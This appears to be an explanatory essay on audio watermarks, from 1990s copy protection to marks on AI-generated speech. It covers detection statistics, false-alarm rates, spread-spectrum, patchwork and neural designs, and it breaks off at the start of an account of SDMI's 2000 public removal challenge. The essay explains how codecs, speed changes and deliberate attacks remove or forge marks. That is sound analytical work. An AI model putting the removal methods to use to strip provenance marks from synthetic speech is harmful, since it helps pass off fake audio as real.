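# Broken audio watermarks in music and broadcasting, and what they predict for marks on AI speech

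## What an audio watermark is and how its reliability is measured

An audio watermark is a signal hidden in a recording that software can detect but listeners are not meant to hear. Since the late 1990s, companies have put watermarks in music, film soundtracks and radio to control copying and count audiences, and other people have removed, bypassed or manipulated many of them. AI companies now add similar marks to synthetic speech so that people can check where a clip came from. Whether these newer marks will fail too depends partly on what they are used for and who benefits if they disappear, and partly on error rates, which are easy to misread.

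The embedder is a program that adds a mark to a recording, called the host, and the detector is a program that looks for the mark. Any bits the mark carries are its payload. In *SoK*, a survey of 22 watermarking schemes, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) write embedding as a function E that takes a host x and a string of bits w and returns the marked audio, E(x, w) = x_w. A second function takes an unknown clip and returns either yes or no, for a zero-bit mark, or a string of bits to compare with w. For a payload, the clip counts as marked if the share of matching bits passes a threshold. Random guessing would match about half. Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, offers both kinds of mark in its product notice *Implicit and explicit watermarks* (2026), one without a message and one with a message the customer chooses.

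Many schemes also need a key, a secret that changes how the embedder hides the mark. The detector must hold the same key, so *Digital Watermarking Security* compares the arrangement to symmetric cryptography, where one secret both encrypts and decrypts a message. Someone who knows the method and extracts the key from a detector can therefore embed marks as well as detect them.

Most commercial marks are robust, meaning they are designed to survive compression, editing and other processing. A fragile mark is designed to break when the file is processed or copied. *Digital watermarking employing both frail and robust watermarks* (Rhoads and Gustafson, 2003), a patent from the watermarking company Digimarc, describes putting one of each in the same file. Copying may destroy the fragile mark but leave the robust one, so a device that finds only the robust mark can infer that the file is a copy.

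### Metadata, fingerprints and classifiers

Some ways of attaching information to a recording are simpler than watermarking. The textbook *Digital Watermarking* mentions putting the information in the file's header or speaking it aloud at the start of an audio clip. Header data (metadata) can hold far more detail than a watermark, and C2PA, a current standard for recording a file's origin, adds a digital signature to it. But metadata is stored separately from the sound, and converting or uploading the file can remove it. A watermark is part of the sound, so it stays with the sound until something damages it.

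An acoustic fingerprint is a summary that software computes from a recording, without changing the audio, and compares with a library of known recordings. This identifies released songs well enough, but it cannot distinguish identical copies sold to different people. It also cannot identify newly generated speech unless the generator's owner kept a record of it.

A classifier also leaves the audio unchanged. It is a model trained on real and synthetic speech that guesses from statistical traces which of the two a clip is. In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, the paper that introduced the AudioSeal speech watermark, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this passive detection and expect it to fail as synthetic voices come closer to real ones. Vendors still combine classifiers with watermarks. The speech-generation company ElevenLabs has a public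 checking tool that, according to its documentation, *Audio detector*, first looks for the company's watermark and falls back on an older classifier if it finds none. For unmodified files, the company reports that this classifier has 99% precision and 80% recall, which means that 99 of every 100 clips it flags are ElevenLabs audio and that it misses one ElevenLabs clip in five. A positive result from the combined tool therefore does not prove that a watermark is present.

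### The jobs of a mark, and who wants it gone

*Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes a copy-control system that film studios, electronics makers and computer companies were then designing. The studios wanted a watermark that told devices whether a film could be copied. It was placed in the picture, though DVD-Audio discs later used the same idea in sound. The mark had to distinguish four states: copy freely, copy once, copy no more and copy never. A compliant recorder that detected "copy never" would refuse to record, and a compliant player would refuse to play a film with that mark from an unscrambled home-recorded disc. The designers, whose motto was "keeping honest people honest", did not expect to stop determined hackers.

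To trace a leak, a watermark must carry a different payload for each recipient or showing. Digital cinema equipment, for example, marks the soundtrack with a time stamp and an equipment identifier, so that a recording made in the auditorium can be traced to the screening. In broadcasting, watermarks are used to count how often music is played. *Tracking Broadcast Music Performances in a Digital Age* (Lush, 2001), written on behalf of composers, called for a mark that could withstand AM radio, voice-overs, redubbing and heavy compression. The newest use is to identify speech as coming from an AI system.

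| Job | Who wants the mark kept | Who wants it gone | Who might want it faked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy control | Studios and record companies | People who copy discs or sell the copies | A pirate who wants an illegal copy to pass as freely copyable |
| Tracing a leak | The owner of the recording | The person who leaked it | A leaker who wants someone else to take the blame |
| Counting plays and audiences | Composers; stations that sell advertising | Few people, perhaps a broadcaster that owes a royalty for each play | A station or composer that gains from a higher count |
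| Declaring AI origin | AI companies, platforms, people whose voices others clone | Anyone who passes off synthetic speech as real | Someone who wants the public to dismiss a genuine recording |

The jobs also differ in who holds the detector. Copy control puts one in every customer's home, including the homes of those who want to defeat it, while a firm that counts radio audiences can give its detectors only to people with little reason to attack them. AI companies have begun to let anyone upload a clip and check it for a watermark. Forgery matters more for AI speech than it did for discs, because a forged mark could discredit a real recording. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher says that nobody can copy SynthID, the Google DeepMind watermark that ElevenLabs uses, onto audio ElevenLabs did not generate, but gives no figures to support this.

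### Inaudibility, payload and robustness

A watermark has to be weak so that listeners don't hear it. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual level of marks added to finished speech at 20 to 30 decibels below the host, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of its power. A zero-bit mark can use all of that energy to show whether the mark is present, but a mark that carries a message has to divide it among the bits, so each added bit leaves less for the others. San Roman and colleagues therefore expect marks with smaller payloads to be more robust. WavMark, an earlier neural watermark that they used for comparison, hides 32 bits in each second of audio and uses 10 of them to help the detector locate the mark, leaving 22 for the message.

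A more powerful watermark is not always easier to hear. San Roman and colleagues measured AudioSeal's mark at 26 decibels below the speech and WavMark's at 38, which makes AudioSeal's about 17 times as powerful. Yet listeners rated the quality of speech marked by AudioSeal at 77 out of 100 and speech marked by WavMark at 72, compared with about 80 for the unmarked originals. The margins of error overlap, so the safe reading is that the stronger mark sounded no worse. AudioSeal's designers trained it to put its energy where louder speech at the same moment and pitch would cover it.

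Cost limits the choice further. Bloom and colleagues reported that makers of DVD drives would allow a detector only about 30,000 logic gates, the basic circuits of a chip, and that 90,000 was a common target for DVD audio. The embedder could be expensive because the studios would need only a few.

How robust a mark must be depends on whether anyone is trying to remove it. Ordinary handling can damage a mark. For example, playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echo, background noise and filtering all at once. Wen and colleagues model a deliberate attack as a minimisation, in which the attacker looks for the available distortion that makes correct extraction least likely, subject to a limit on how much worse the audio may sound. A mark can pass every test of ordinary processing and still fail against an attacker, who needs to find only one weak spot. The same distortion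 may also arise from both ordinary handling and attack. In the DVD work, small sideways shifts of the picture could come from a cheap video recorder or from a pirate, and Bloom and colleagues concluded that a mark unable to survive them was useless for copy protection.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector can miss a mark or report one that is not there. In Bloom and colleagues' DVD examples, the second error would have stopped a couple from ever watching their wedding video, or all football fans from recording the Super Bowl.

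Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a clip counts as marked. The choice is easy on undamaged audio. *AudioMarkBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark, found a threshold at which AudioSeal almost never missed a mark or flagged an unmarked clip. Processing makes the choice harder because it can lower the scores of marked clips towards those of unmarked ones. A threshold low enough to catch the damaged marks may then also flag unmarked speech.

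A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, so researchers often fix the false-positive rate and report the detection rate at that level. To measure the detection rate at 1% false positives, they set the threshold so that the detector flags 1 in 100 unmarked clips, then count the share of marked clips that score above it. O'Reilly and colleagues did this with 200 marked and 200 unmarked five-second clips, resetting the threshold for each kind of processing. This can make the watermark look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the operator of a public detector doesn't know how a clip was processed and so can't set the threshold to match.

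One percent is also a lenient standard. At that rate, 10 million unmarked clips give 100,000 false alarms. Suppose the same stream holds 100,000 marked clips and the detector finds 90% of them. It then raises 90,000 correct flags and 100,000 wrong ones, so a flagged clip is more likely unmarked than marked. San Roman and colleagues give a harsher case: a platform with a billion clips a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 50% would have to review about a million clips by hand every day and would still miss half the marked ones. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that large services may need a rate below 0.1%. They used 1% because the marks they tested often failed even there. (The 99% precision of ElevenLabs' classifier is open to the same objection, since precision falls when few of the clips under test come from ElevenLabs.)

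A payload seems to offer a way to calculate the false-positive rate without testing. If the detector reads k bits from an unmarked clip, and each is an independent fair coin flip, the chance that at least t of them match the expected payload is

P = [C(k, t) + C(k, t+1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k. With a 16-bit payload all 16 match once in 65,536 tries. Compression may flip a bit or two in a clip that really is marked, so an operator might settle for 14. There are 120 ways to match exactly 14 bits, 16 ways to match 15 and one way to match all, and 137 out of 65,536 is about 0.2%. Accepting more than one payload costs more still. If a company gives each of 1,000 models its own 16-bit payload and counts an exact match with any of them, the chance of a false match is 1,000 in 65,536, or about 1.5%.

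The formula's weak point is its assumption that the bits decoded from unmarked audio behave like coin flips. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested this assumption on the bits that WavMark's decoder returned for 10,000 genuine speech samples, and concluded that the theoretical guarantee "is not valid in practice". According to San Roman and colleagues, this can happen because early watermarking assumed that every clip examined carried a mark, so designers never trained their decoders on unmarked audio. If such a decoder keeps returning similar strings for ordinary speech, an owner whose payload resembles them will get many false alarms and another owner almost none, even though the average over all possible payloads still agrees with the formula.

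Without the formula, testers can only count false alarms, which takes many unmarked clips. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark with a target of at most one false alarm in 1,000, calculates that a detector would have to process 3,688 independent unmarked sources without an error to establish that rate. A detector whose true rate was exactly 1 in 1,000 would do this about 2.5% of the time. The benchmark's own collection was far too small for this, as are the 200 unmarked clips in O'Reilly and colleagues' test. That test was adequate for showing that marks disappear, but it could not have certified a detector for a large platform.

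### Why a missing mark does not show that speech is human

A clip may be synthetic even if a detector finds no mark. According to OpenAI's help page, the clip may predate the marking, come from a product that does not mark, have lost its mark to compression or editing, or be too short. Each detector also reads only certain marks. ElevenLabs' tool recognises only the company's own, and third-party models offered through ElevenLabs generally leave their output unmarked. Google's public detector reads marks from more companies. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. None of these detectors can identify speech from a generator that never adds a mark.

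Failing to find a watermark may be only weak evidence that a person spoke. In an invented but plausible example, a detector checks 100 human clips and 100 synthetic ones, and 40 of the synthetic clips carry a mark it can read. It finds 36 of those marks (90%) and wrongly flags one human clip. Of the 163 clips with no mark found, 64 are synthetic. The chance that a clip is synthetic therefore falls only from 50% to 39% when the detector finds no mark.

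### From the 1990s to 2026

*The first 50 years of electronic watermarking* (2002) dates the technique to 1954, but commercial interest grew in the 1990s with the fear of perfect digital copies. In 1997 the industry group working on DVD copy protection received watermarking proposals from eleven companies after a public call. Stereophile's *Watermarking* (2000) reported that the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a body set up by the music industry, had decided to go ahead with watermarking despite protests from engineers. Over the next two decades marks went into radio programmes and film soundtracks, and disc players checked the soundtracks for them. Much of the research then turned to neural networks, and AudioSeal, designed specifically for AI speech, appeared in 2024. ElevenLabs began adding SynthID marks in June 2026, and its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* confirms that none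 of its earlier audio has one. OpenAI added SynthID to its audio on 31 July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October, and Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a single place to check content from Google and its industry partners.

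## How marks are hidden and read, from spread spectrum to neural networks

A detector can find a mark that has only a thousandth of the power of the audio that carries it, and it doesn't need the unmarked original. It can do this because it has a description of the mark's pattern, and because evidence too weak to notice in one sample adds up over tens of thousands of samples. Marks on AI speech still rely on both, as marks did in the 1990s. Neural networks have changed how designers create the patterns, but most of the patterns are still faint.

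### Echo hiding

Listeners do not hear an echo as a separate sound if it follows within about a thousandth of a second, though it colours the sound a little. *Echo hiding* (Gruhl, Lu and Bender, 1996) used such echoes to put identification tags into audio. In a later patent, Bender, Gruhl and Morimoto (1999) used the echo's delay to represent the hidden value. One delay can mean 0 and a slightly longer one 1. The embedder cuts the recording into short stretches and gives each the echo for its bit.

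The detector has to find the delay without the clean recording. An echo strengthens some frequencies and weakens others at regular intervals. A delay of one millisecond, for instance, produces a ripple that repeats every 1,000 hertz across the spectrum. In a method called cepstrum analysis, the detector takes the logarithm of the spectrum, which turns the echo's multiplying effect into an added ripple. It then runs a second frequency analysis, in which the ripple appears as a peak at the delay.

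Peaks also come from the voice itself, which repeats at its own pitch, and from the natural echoes of a room. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Fedyanin found that too many bits were still wrong at an acceptable sound quality, and they proposed an extra layer of coding to remove the errors. The basic scheme also has no secret, so anyone who runs the same analysis can see the echo.

### Spread spectrum

Radio engineers use spread spectrum to send a signal so thinly across a wide band of frequencies that background noise hides it. Cox and colleagues applied the idea to image watermarks in 1997, and *Survey of Spread Spectrum Based Audio Watermarking Schemes* notes that it also works for sound.

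From a secret key, the embedder generates a long sequence s of +1s and −1s that looks random. It multiplies the sequence by a small strength a and adds it to the host x:

y = x + a·s

The detector uses the same key to regenerate s. It multiplies the received audio by s, element by element, and takes the average over all N elements:

c = (1/N) Σ yᵢsᵢ = a + (1/N) Σ xᵢsᵢ

Every sᵢ² equals 1, so the mark contributes exactly *a*. The sequence flips the signs of the host's values at random, so they mostly cancel when averaged. If the host behaves like noise with standard deviation σ, this average has mean zero and standard deviation σ/√N. The output therefore clusters around *a* for marked audio and around zero for unmarked audio. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, point out that no other detector does better when the host's values are independent and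 follow a bell curve.

A mark 30 decibels below such a host has an amplitude about 31.6 times smaller, so a is σ/31.6. One second of CD-quality audio has 44,100 samples, and the square root of 44,100 is 210, so the output for marked audio is 210/31.6, or about 6.6, standard deviations above chance. Speech systems often use 16,000 samples per second, and at that rate the output for the same mark is only 4 standard deviations above chance.

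The operator must set the threshold between zero and a, so only part of that margin protects against each kind of error. With the threshold halfway, the CD-quality detector misses about 1 in 2,200 marked seconds and flags unmarked seconds at the same rate. For the speech detector, both rates are about 1 in 44. If speech really were noise, ten seconds of it would raise the margin to 12.6 standard deviations and cut both rates to roughly 1 in 8 billion.

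The sequence can also carry a message. Multiplying a stretch of s by −1 reverses the sign of the correlation there without changing its size, so each stretch can hold one bit. But if one second of speech carries 16 bits, each bit gets only 1,000 samples. The margin for each bit falls to one standard deviation, and about one bit in six is read incorrectly.

Kirovski and Malvar had to correct for the ways real audio differs from noise. A long steady note on a piano or saxophone can line up with a run of +1s and set off a false alarm, so they made the signs alternate more often than they would by chance. They also filtered out the broad shape of the spectrum before correlating. This cut the variance of the host audio by a factor of almost four, which has the same effect as reading almost four times as much audio.

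*Improved Spread Spectrum* (Malvar and Florencio, 2003) describes a way to reduce the host term. The embedder knows the host signal, so it can calculate in advance how the host happens to correlate with s and compensate. In some of the paper's examples, this improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 decibels over ordinary spread spectrum.

### When the detector loses its place

All of this works only if the detector lines up its copy of s with the one in the audio. If the audio shifts by a single sample, the detector compares each +1 or −1 in the mark with its neighbour, which matches it only half the time, so the mark's contribution averages out to zero. The detector then responds as it would to unmarked audio, even though the mark remains at full strength.

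A detector can deal with a shifted clip by trying many starting points. A change of speed is harder because the error grows as the clip plays, so the two sequences may agree at the start and be out of step a moment later. Watermark engineers call such problems desynchronisation.

Kirovski and Malvar dealt with this misalignment partly by marking frequency components instead of individual samples. They changed the strength of components between 200 hertz and 2 kilohertz, typically by 0.5 to 2.5 decibels. Each +1 or −1 in the pattern covered a patch of neighbouring frequencies and typically 5 to 10 successive frames. The detector read only the middle of each patch, so it still read from the right patch if the audio drifted slightly. For larger, constant changes of speed or pitch, the detector repeated the correlation with stretched and squeezed versions of the pattern, 105 of them in a typical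 implementation.

Kirovski and Malvar put 80 clips of 15 seconds each through common editing tools and deliberate attacks, and their detector made no errors. But each mark took up 11 to 22 seconds of audio, and the message rate was only half a bit to one bit per second. The repetition also made the mark less secure, as they acknowledged, because a pattern that repeats each element many times is easier for an attacker to estimate from the marked audio.

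### Patchwork

Patchwork uses a key to pick two random sets of frequency components, A and B. In unmarked audio, the average strengths of the two sets should be about equal because the sets were picked at random. The embedder slightly raises the components in A and slightly lowers those in B. The detector then checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. In the notation above, this is close to a spread-spectrum mark whose sequence is +1 on A, −1 on B and 0 everywhere else. Its reliability also grows with the square root of the number of components.

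The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's described a patchwork mark that hides one bit in every 116 milliseconds of CD-quality audio, or about nine bits per second. In *Modified patchwork algorithm* (2003), Yeo and Kim reported a version that withstood MP3 and AAC compression.

The open-source program audiowmark, which hides 128 bits, works in much the same way. *Security Analysis of the audiowmark Scheme* (Guo, Lin and colleagues) describes how it cuts the audio into frames of 1,024 samples, about 23 milliseconds each, and uses a secret key to sort selected frequency components into groups named "up", "down" and "keep". To encode one bit value, it amplifies the "up" components and weakens the "down" components. For the other, it does the reverse. The detector calculates the difference in average log power between the "up" and "down" groups. The sign of the difference gives the bit, and its size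 gives the detector's confidence.

To make this usable on real files, some frames carry a fixed alternating pattern that lets the detector find where a message begins, and an error-correcting code repairs bits damaged by compression. Guo and colleagues count audiowmark among the inspirations for WavMark, one of the first neural speech watermarks.

### Why speech is a poorer host than music

A dense pop recording covers a mark nearly all the time. Speech stops between phrases and falls silent briefly inside words, such as before a "p" or a "t". Nothing covers the mark in those gaps, so the embedder must either leave it out or risk someone hearing it.

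Kirovski and Malvar had this problem even with music. Their program spread the mark over a whole frame, and if up to 10 milliseconds of the frame were quiet, the mark could become audible as noise just before the next sound. They left such frames unmarked and lost little by doing so, because these frames were rare in their collection, which was mostly music, though they are far more common in speech.

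If pauses take up a third of the second of speech in the earlier calculation, the margin drops from 4 standard deviations to about 3.3, and the error rates with a halfway threshold rise from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 20. Speech clips can also be very short. A five-second voice message would end before even the shortest of Kirovski and Malvar's marks was complete.

### Training an embedder and a detector together

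In classical methods, a person decides where the mark goes and writes a matching detector. For a neural watermark, designers express their goals as a number to minimise, called the loss, and an optimisation procedure adjusts two networks until the loss is low. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) and *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) describe recent examples in enough detail to follow each step.

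The embedder takes a speech clip, and usually a random message, and returns a marked clip. A simulated distortion then damages the marked clip, perhaps by adding noise, filtering it or compressing it. The detector receives the damaged clip and estimates whether it carries a mark and what each bit is. The training program computes the loss, works out how each of the networks' internal numbers affects it, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. NeuMark's training repeated these steps 150,000 times and took about 97 hours on four graphics cards.

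NeuMark's loss has one part for bit errors and another for audibility. The part for bit errors uses cross-entropy, which for each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct value. This value is 0.11 when the probability is 90%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 2.3 when it is 10%.

To measure how audible the mark is, the program compares spectrograms (charts of how strong each frequency is at each moment) of the clips before and after marking. A third network, the discriminator, classifies clips as marked or clean, and the embedder's loss rises when the discriminator classifies them correctly.

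The designers then choose how much each part counts. NeuMark gives message errors a weight of 10 and each of the four quality measures a weight of 1 or 2. A higher weight on message errors pushes the embedder towards a stronger, more audible mark, so these weights play roughly the same role as the strength a in spread spectrum.

Juvela's mark is zero-bit, and its detection loss is simpler:

L = E[(1 − D(C(x)))² + D(C(x_w))²]

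Here x is the clean clip, x_w the marked one, C the distortion and D the detector's score, which should be 1 for clean audio and 0 for marked audio. E is the average over training clips. Half of the loss comes from clean clips, so this detector trains on unmarked speech, which early neural decoders did not.

Silence needs special treatment here too. NeuMark uses a program to label which frames contain speech and leaves the silent frames out of the detection loss, so that it isn't trained to mark pauses.

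Compression complicates the optimisation, which depends on calculating how a small change in the marked audio affects the detector's output. A codec rounds its values, so a small change before rounding usually has no effect afterwards. Designers work around this by applying the rounding when audio passes through the codec but ignoring it when they calculate the adjustments. Juvela modified the published code of three neural codecs to make this possible.

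How well a detector works depends heavily on the distortions used in training. Juvela trained seven copies of the same model that differed only in what came between embedder and detector. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the copy trained with the neural codec EnCodec in the middle found 99.7% of marks after EnCodec but only 1.1% after a different codec, Mimi. It found only 21% of marks in speech that had gone through no codec, because its training had included no such speech. NeuMark avoided this problem because its training often left the audio undistorted.

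### AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre

Most later tests of speech watermarks use three designs from 2023 and 2024.

WavMark (2023) works on the spectrogram, and its decoder returns a probability for every bit. If the same 32-bit code is repeated in several one-second segments, a tester can average the probabilities before deciding each bit, as Juvela did. Longer audio therefore makes the code easier to read accurately, just as it helps the correlation detector.

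AudioSeal (2024) adds its mark directly to the waveform, and its detector scores every sample separately. A clip's overall score can then be the share of samples that score above one half. Scoring each sample helps when someone may have inserted a few synthetic words into a genuine sentence, because the detector can locate the marked words without the rest of the recording diluting the evidence. The training distortions included noise, filters, MP3 and EnCodec.

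Timbre (2024) instead aims to protect a speaker whose recordings someone might use to train a voice clone. The speaker marks the recordings before publishing them, and the mark is meant to reappear in whatever the clone says. *LambdaMark* (2026) calls this property radioactivity. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) classifies Timbre as a frequency-domain method, while Wen and colleagues call it a hybrid of the time and frequency domains.

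SilentCipher, which often appears beside these three, combines training with the older idea of using a model of psychoacoustic masking to decide where the mark can go. Masking is the way a loud sound hides a quieter one near it.

The three main designs keep the pattern in the trained networks themselves rather than in a separate secret like the sequence s, so anyone who has the detector can read the mark. *MelShield* (2026) returns to a key because, it argues, keyed verification makes the detector harder to misuse or probe. It adds a spread-spectrum mark, with a different key for each user, to the spectrogram that a speech generator produces before the waveform. The network that turns the spectrogram into sound doesn't need to be retrained.

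### Marks in a codec's internal code

WavMark, AudioSeal and Timbre are post-hoc marks, added to finished audio. Many designs from 2025 and 2026 add the mark closer to the point where the speech is generated.

Several start from the neural codec, a trained network that compresses audio into a code and rebuilds the audio from it. Its encoder turns each short frame of sound into a list of numbers and replaces the list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook approximates the difference between the list and that entry, a third approximates the difference that remains, and so on. The index numbers of the chosen entries are called tokens, and the decoder turns them back into sound. SpeechTokenizer, the codec that NeuMark uses, has eight codebooks and 50 frames per second.

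NeuMark adds its 16-bit message to each of the eight layers before decoding. Of two related designs, TraceableSpeech adds the message after summing the layers, and VoiceMark marks only the seven layers that describe the speaker, skipping the first, which mainly holds the words. All three were designed in the hope that whatever one codec keeps, another will keep too, along with the mark.

This method passes the audio through the codec, which lowers its quality. Wu and colleagues compared TraceableSpeech's output with the original recordings and found a difference only 1 decibel below the speech, or almost as strong. The codec caused most of it. When the output was compared with the same speech rebuilt without a mark, the difference was 13 decibels below the speech. PESQ, a computed score of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.6, was 2.5 for the first comparison and 4.2 for the second.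 So the mark did little harm to speech that had to go through the codec anyway, but the method would be a poor choice for marking a good studio recording.

Juvela instead put the mark in the decoder, the program that turns tokens back into sound, and left the codec's encoder and codebooks unchanged. Speech generators that already produce those tokens could therefore get marked speech from the new decoder without any changes to the generators.

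*LambdaMark* places its mark in a representation of what the sound means rather than how it sounds. It claims to be the first to do so and says that all earlier schemes altered the waveform or spectrogram directly. The claim about earlier schemes is too broad, since TraceableSpeech and VoiceMark had already marked a codec's internal code.

### Marks in the generator's choice of tokens

A generation-time mark comes from steering the generator's choices. Many speech generators, like text models, pick one token after another, drawing each from a list of probabilities. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (Milis, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adapts a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues devised for text in 2023.

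At each step, a pseudorandom rule that depends on the last h tokens splits the codec's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The generator makes every green token somewhat more likely and then draws as usual. To read the mark, the detector encodes the audio back into tokens, recreates the lists and counts the green ones. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, unmarked audio should give about γN green tokens out of N. The detector computes

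z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1−γ)N),

where G is the number it found. As with the correlation detector, z says how many standard deviations the result lies above chance, and for a given strength of steering it grows with √N.

In text the detector sees exactly the tokens that the model chose. In audio it doesn't, because a codec that decodes tokens into sound and encodes the sound again gets some of them wrong. A wrong token also spoils the lists for the tokens that follow it. If each token survives with probability r and steering raises the share of green tokens to g, Milis and colleagues show that the expected score is

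z = √N · (g − γ) / √(γ(1−γ)) · r^(h+1).

A watermark that splits the vocabulary evenly into green and red lists and makes 70% of 500 tokens green would give a z of about 8.9 if every token were recovered correctly. If only half of the tokens were, z would fall to 4.5 when the lists don't depend on earlier tokens, to 2.2 when they depend on one, and to 1.1 when they depend on two.

Keeping the lists fixed might solve this, but the same tokens would then be green in every clip. If common speech sounds happen to be on the green list, unmarked speech may score high as well.

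Earlier designers retrained the codec to return the same tokens. Milis and colleagues instead kept the codec as it was and passed a collection of recordings through it twice to count which tokens it confused. They found that it usually confused a token with one of a few neighbours. They grouped these neighbours into clusters and gave every token in a cluster the same colour, green or red, so most confusions no longer changed the colour. In the example, if 80% of tokens come back in the right cluster, lists that depend on one earlier token give a z of 5.7 instead of 2.2.

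The mark barely affected sound quality. On an automatic quality measure, conversational speech from the model Moshi scored 3.53 out of 5 when it was marked using lists that didn't depend on earlier tokens, compared with 3.54 when it was unmarked. But only someone who controls the generator can add this kind of mark, and it can't be added to an existing recording.

### Marks in the choice of words

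*SSTMark* (Chu, Chen and Lu, 2026) puts the mark in the words rather than the sound. Its program transcribes a generated clip, rewrites the transcript and has a synthetic voice speak the new version. Each word counts as 0 or 1, depending on a secret key, the word itself and the word before it. The program replaces some of the 0 words with synonyms that count as 1, provided that the meaning stays close. The detector transcribes a suspect clip and checks whether it contains too many 1s, since ordinary text has about equal numbers of both.

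The mark survives as long as a speech recogniser can make out the words. But speech contains far fewer words than audio samples. Ten seconds holds about 25 words, and if 70% of them count as 1, the result is only 2 standard deviations above chance. Reaching 4 standard deviations at the same rate takes 100 words, or about 40 seconds of speech.

The method also cannot mark speech whose wording can't change, such as an audiobook or a quotation. Since the detector uses only a transcript, it would flag a person who read marked text aloud. A positive result is therefore evidence of where the words came from, but it does not establish whether the voice is synthetic.

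### What Google has published about SynthID audio

SynthID is the hardest current mark to place among these designs because Google has said little about the audio version. Google DeepMind's undated page *SynthID* describes software that converts the waveform into a spectrogram, adds the watermark there and converts the result back, using unspecified "audio properties" to keep the mark inaudible. According to the page, the mark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, and the detector can check different points in a track separately. Google first used the audio mark in November 2023, on music from its Lyria model.

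The page does not give the mark's strength or payload size, the networks' structure, the distortions used in training, or any error rates. Without these, outsiders cannot calculate a margin like the ones above or check the robustness claims against a stated false-positive rate.

Google has been much more open about other media. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the image version at length and says its conclusions about deployment and threats also apply to audio. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the system as two trained networks, an embedder that adds the mark to finished images and a detector that reads it. The detector has separate outputs for whether a mark is present and for a payload. The external version carries 136 bits. Google can retrain the detector as new attacks appear, but the embedder has to stay compatible with everything already released.

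SynthID is the name for several quite different methods, so error rates on speech can't be inferred from figures for images. The text version works by steering the choice of tokens. The audio version may work like the image version, because adding a mark to a spectrogram seems to be something done after the speech is generated. That would also explain how other companies can apply SynthID to their own speech.

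### What training changed, and what it left alone

Training made alignment much easier. Kirovski and Malvar's detector had to search through dozens of stretched patterns, whereas AudioSeal's scores each sample and needs no search when someone has cut the clip. Even without a neural network, the conventional decoder described in *Audio watermarking over the air with modulated self correlation* needs no explicit synchronisation, because it compares the audio with itself instead of with an outside sequence. Training has not solved the whole problem, since Wu and colleagues found that AudioSeal and WavMark did no better than chance after a change of speed.

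Marks also became much shorter. WavMark fits 32 bits into a second of audio, while Kirovski and Malvar's system fit one at most. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older system, which carried fewer bits per second so that it could withstand deliberate attacks.

Inaudible marks existed before neural networks. Kirovski and Malvar reported that trained listeners could not reliably tell marked music from the original. In Juvela's listening test, 26 people compared marked speech with natural speech on a scale from −3 to 3. AudioSeal averaged −0.14 and WavMark −0.29, both too close to zero to count as a difference. Training added a way to find good places to hide a mark in speech without a hand-written rule for each kind of sound.

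It also gave designers a general way to prepare for distortions. Kirovski and Malvar had to invent a separate remedy for each one, while a modern designer can train a system on any distortion that a computer can simulate. But as Juvela's seven models show, training for one codec may give almost no protection against another.

The strength of post-hoc marks relative to the audio has hardly changed, though the older marks were, if anything, stronger. Wu and colleagues measured Timbre's mark at 28 decibels below the speech, between AudioSeal's and WavMark's. A change of 1 decibel, well within Kirovski and Malvar's range, alters a frequency component by about 12%, so their mark was only about 19 decibels below the music in the band they used.

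A codec saves space by discarding sound that listeners won't miss, which can include a faint mark designed to go unnoticed. *LambdaMark* similarly argues that some removal methods work on several schemes because those schemes rely on the same limits of hearing to hide their marks, and so have similar weaknesses. Marks in tokens or words avoid this problem, but they require control of the generator or the freedom to change the script. Google describes SynthID's audio mark, which Rijo reports was in 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, as an addition to a spectrogram.

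## The music industry's public test of 2000

Google has not published the design of its audio watermark, so outsiders must test it without knowing how it works. Researchers faced the same problem in September 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music, electronics and software companies, invited the public to attack four audio watermarks whose designs it kept secret. In about three weeks, a team from Princeton, Rice and Xerox defeated all four, according to SDMI's automatic checks. SDMI replied that those checks were only the first stage of its judging.

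### What SDMI wanted from two marks

SDMI wanted portable players to refuse pirated copies of new music but still play the CDs that people already owned. Leonardo Chiariglione, its executive director until early 2001, describes the plan in *open content protection*. A robust mark would identify a song as a new release. If a player didn't find this mark, it would treat the song as old and play it without restriction. If it did, it would check for a second, fragile mark, which MP3 compression would destroy. If the fragile mark was missing, the song had probably been compressed without authorisation, and the player would refuse it.

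SDMI chose the robust mark first, in October 1999. It came from Aris Technologies, which soon renamed itself Verance (The Register, *SDMI embarks on Phase II of universal digital music spec*, 2000). In February 2000 SDMI asked companies to propose the second part of the system, which it called Phase II.

A pirate could defeat the two-mark plan in two ways. Removing the robust mark would make a new song look old, so the player would never check for the fragile one. Restoring the fragile mark after compression would make an illegal copy look legitimate. The contest tested only the removal of the robust mark.

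### The rules of the contest

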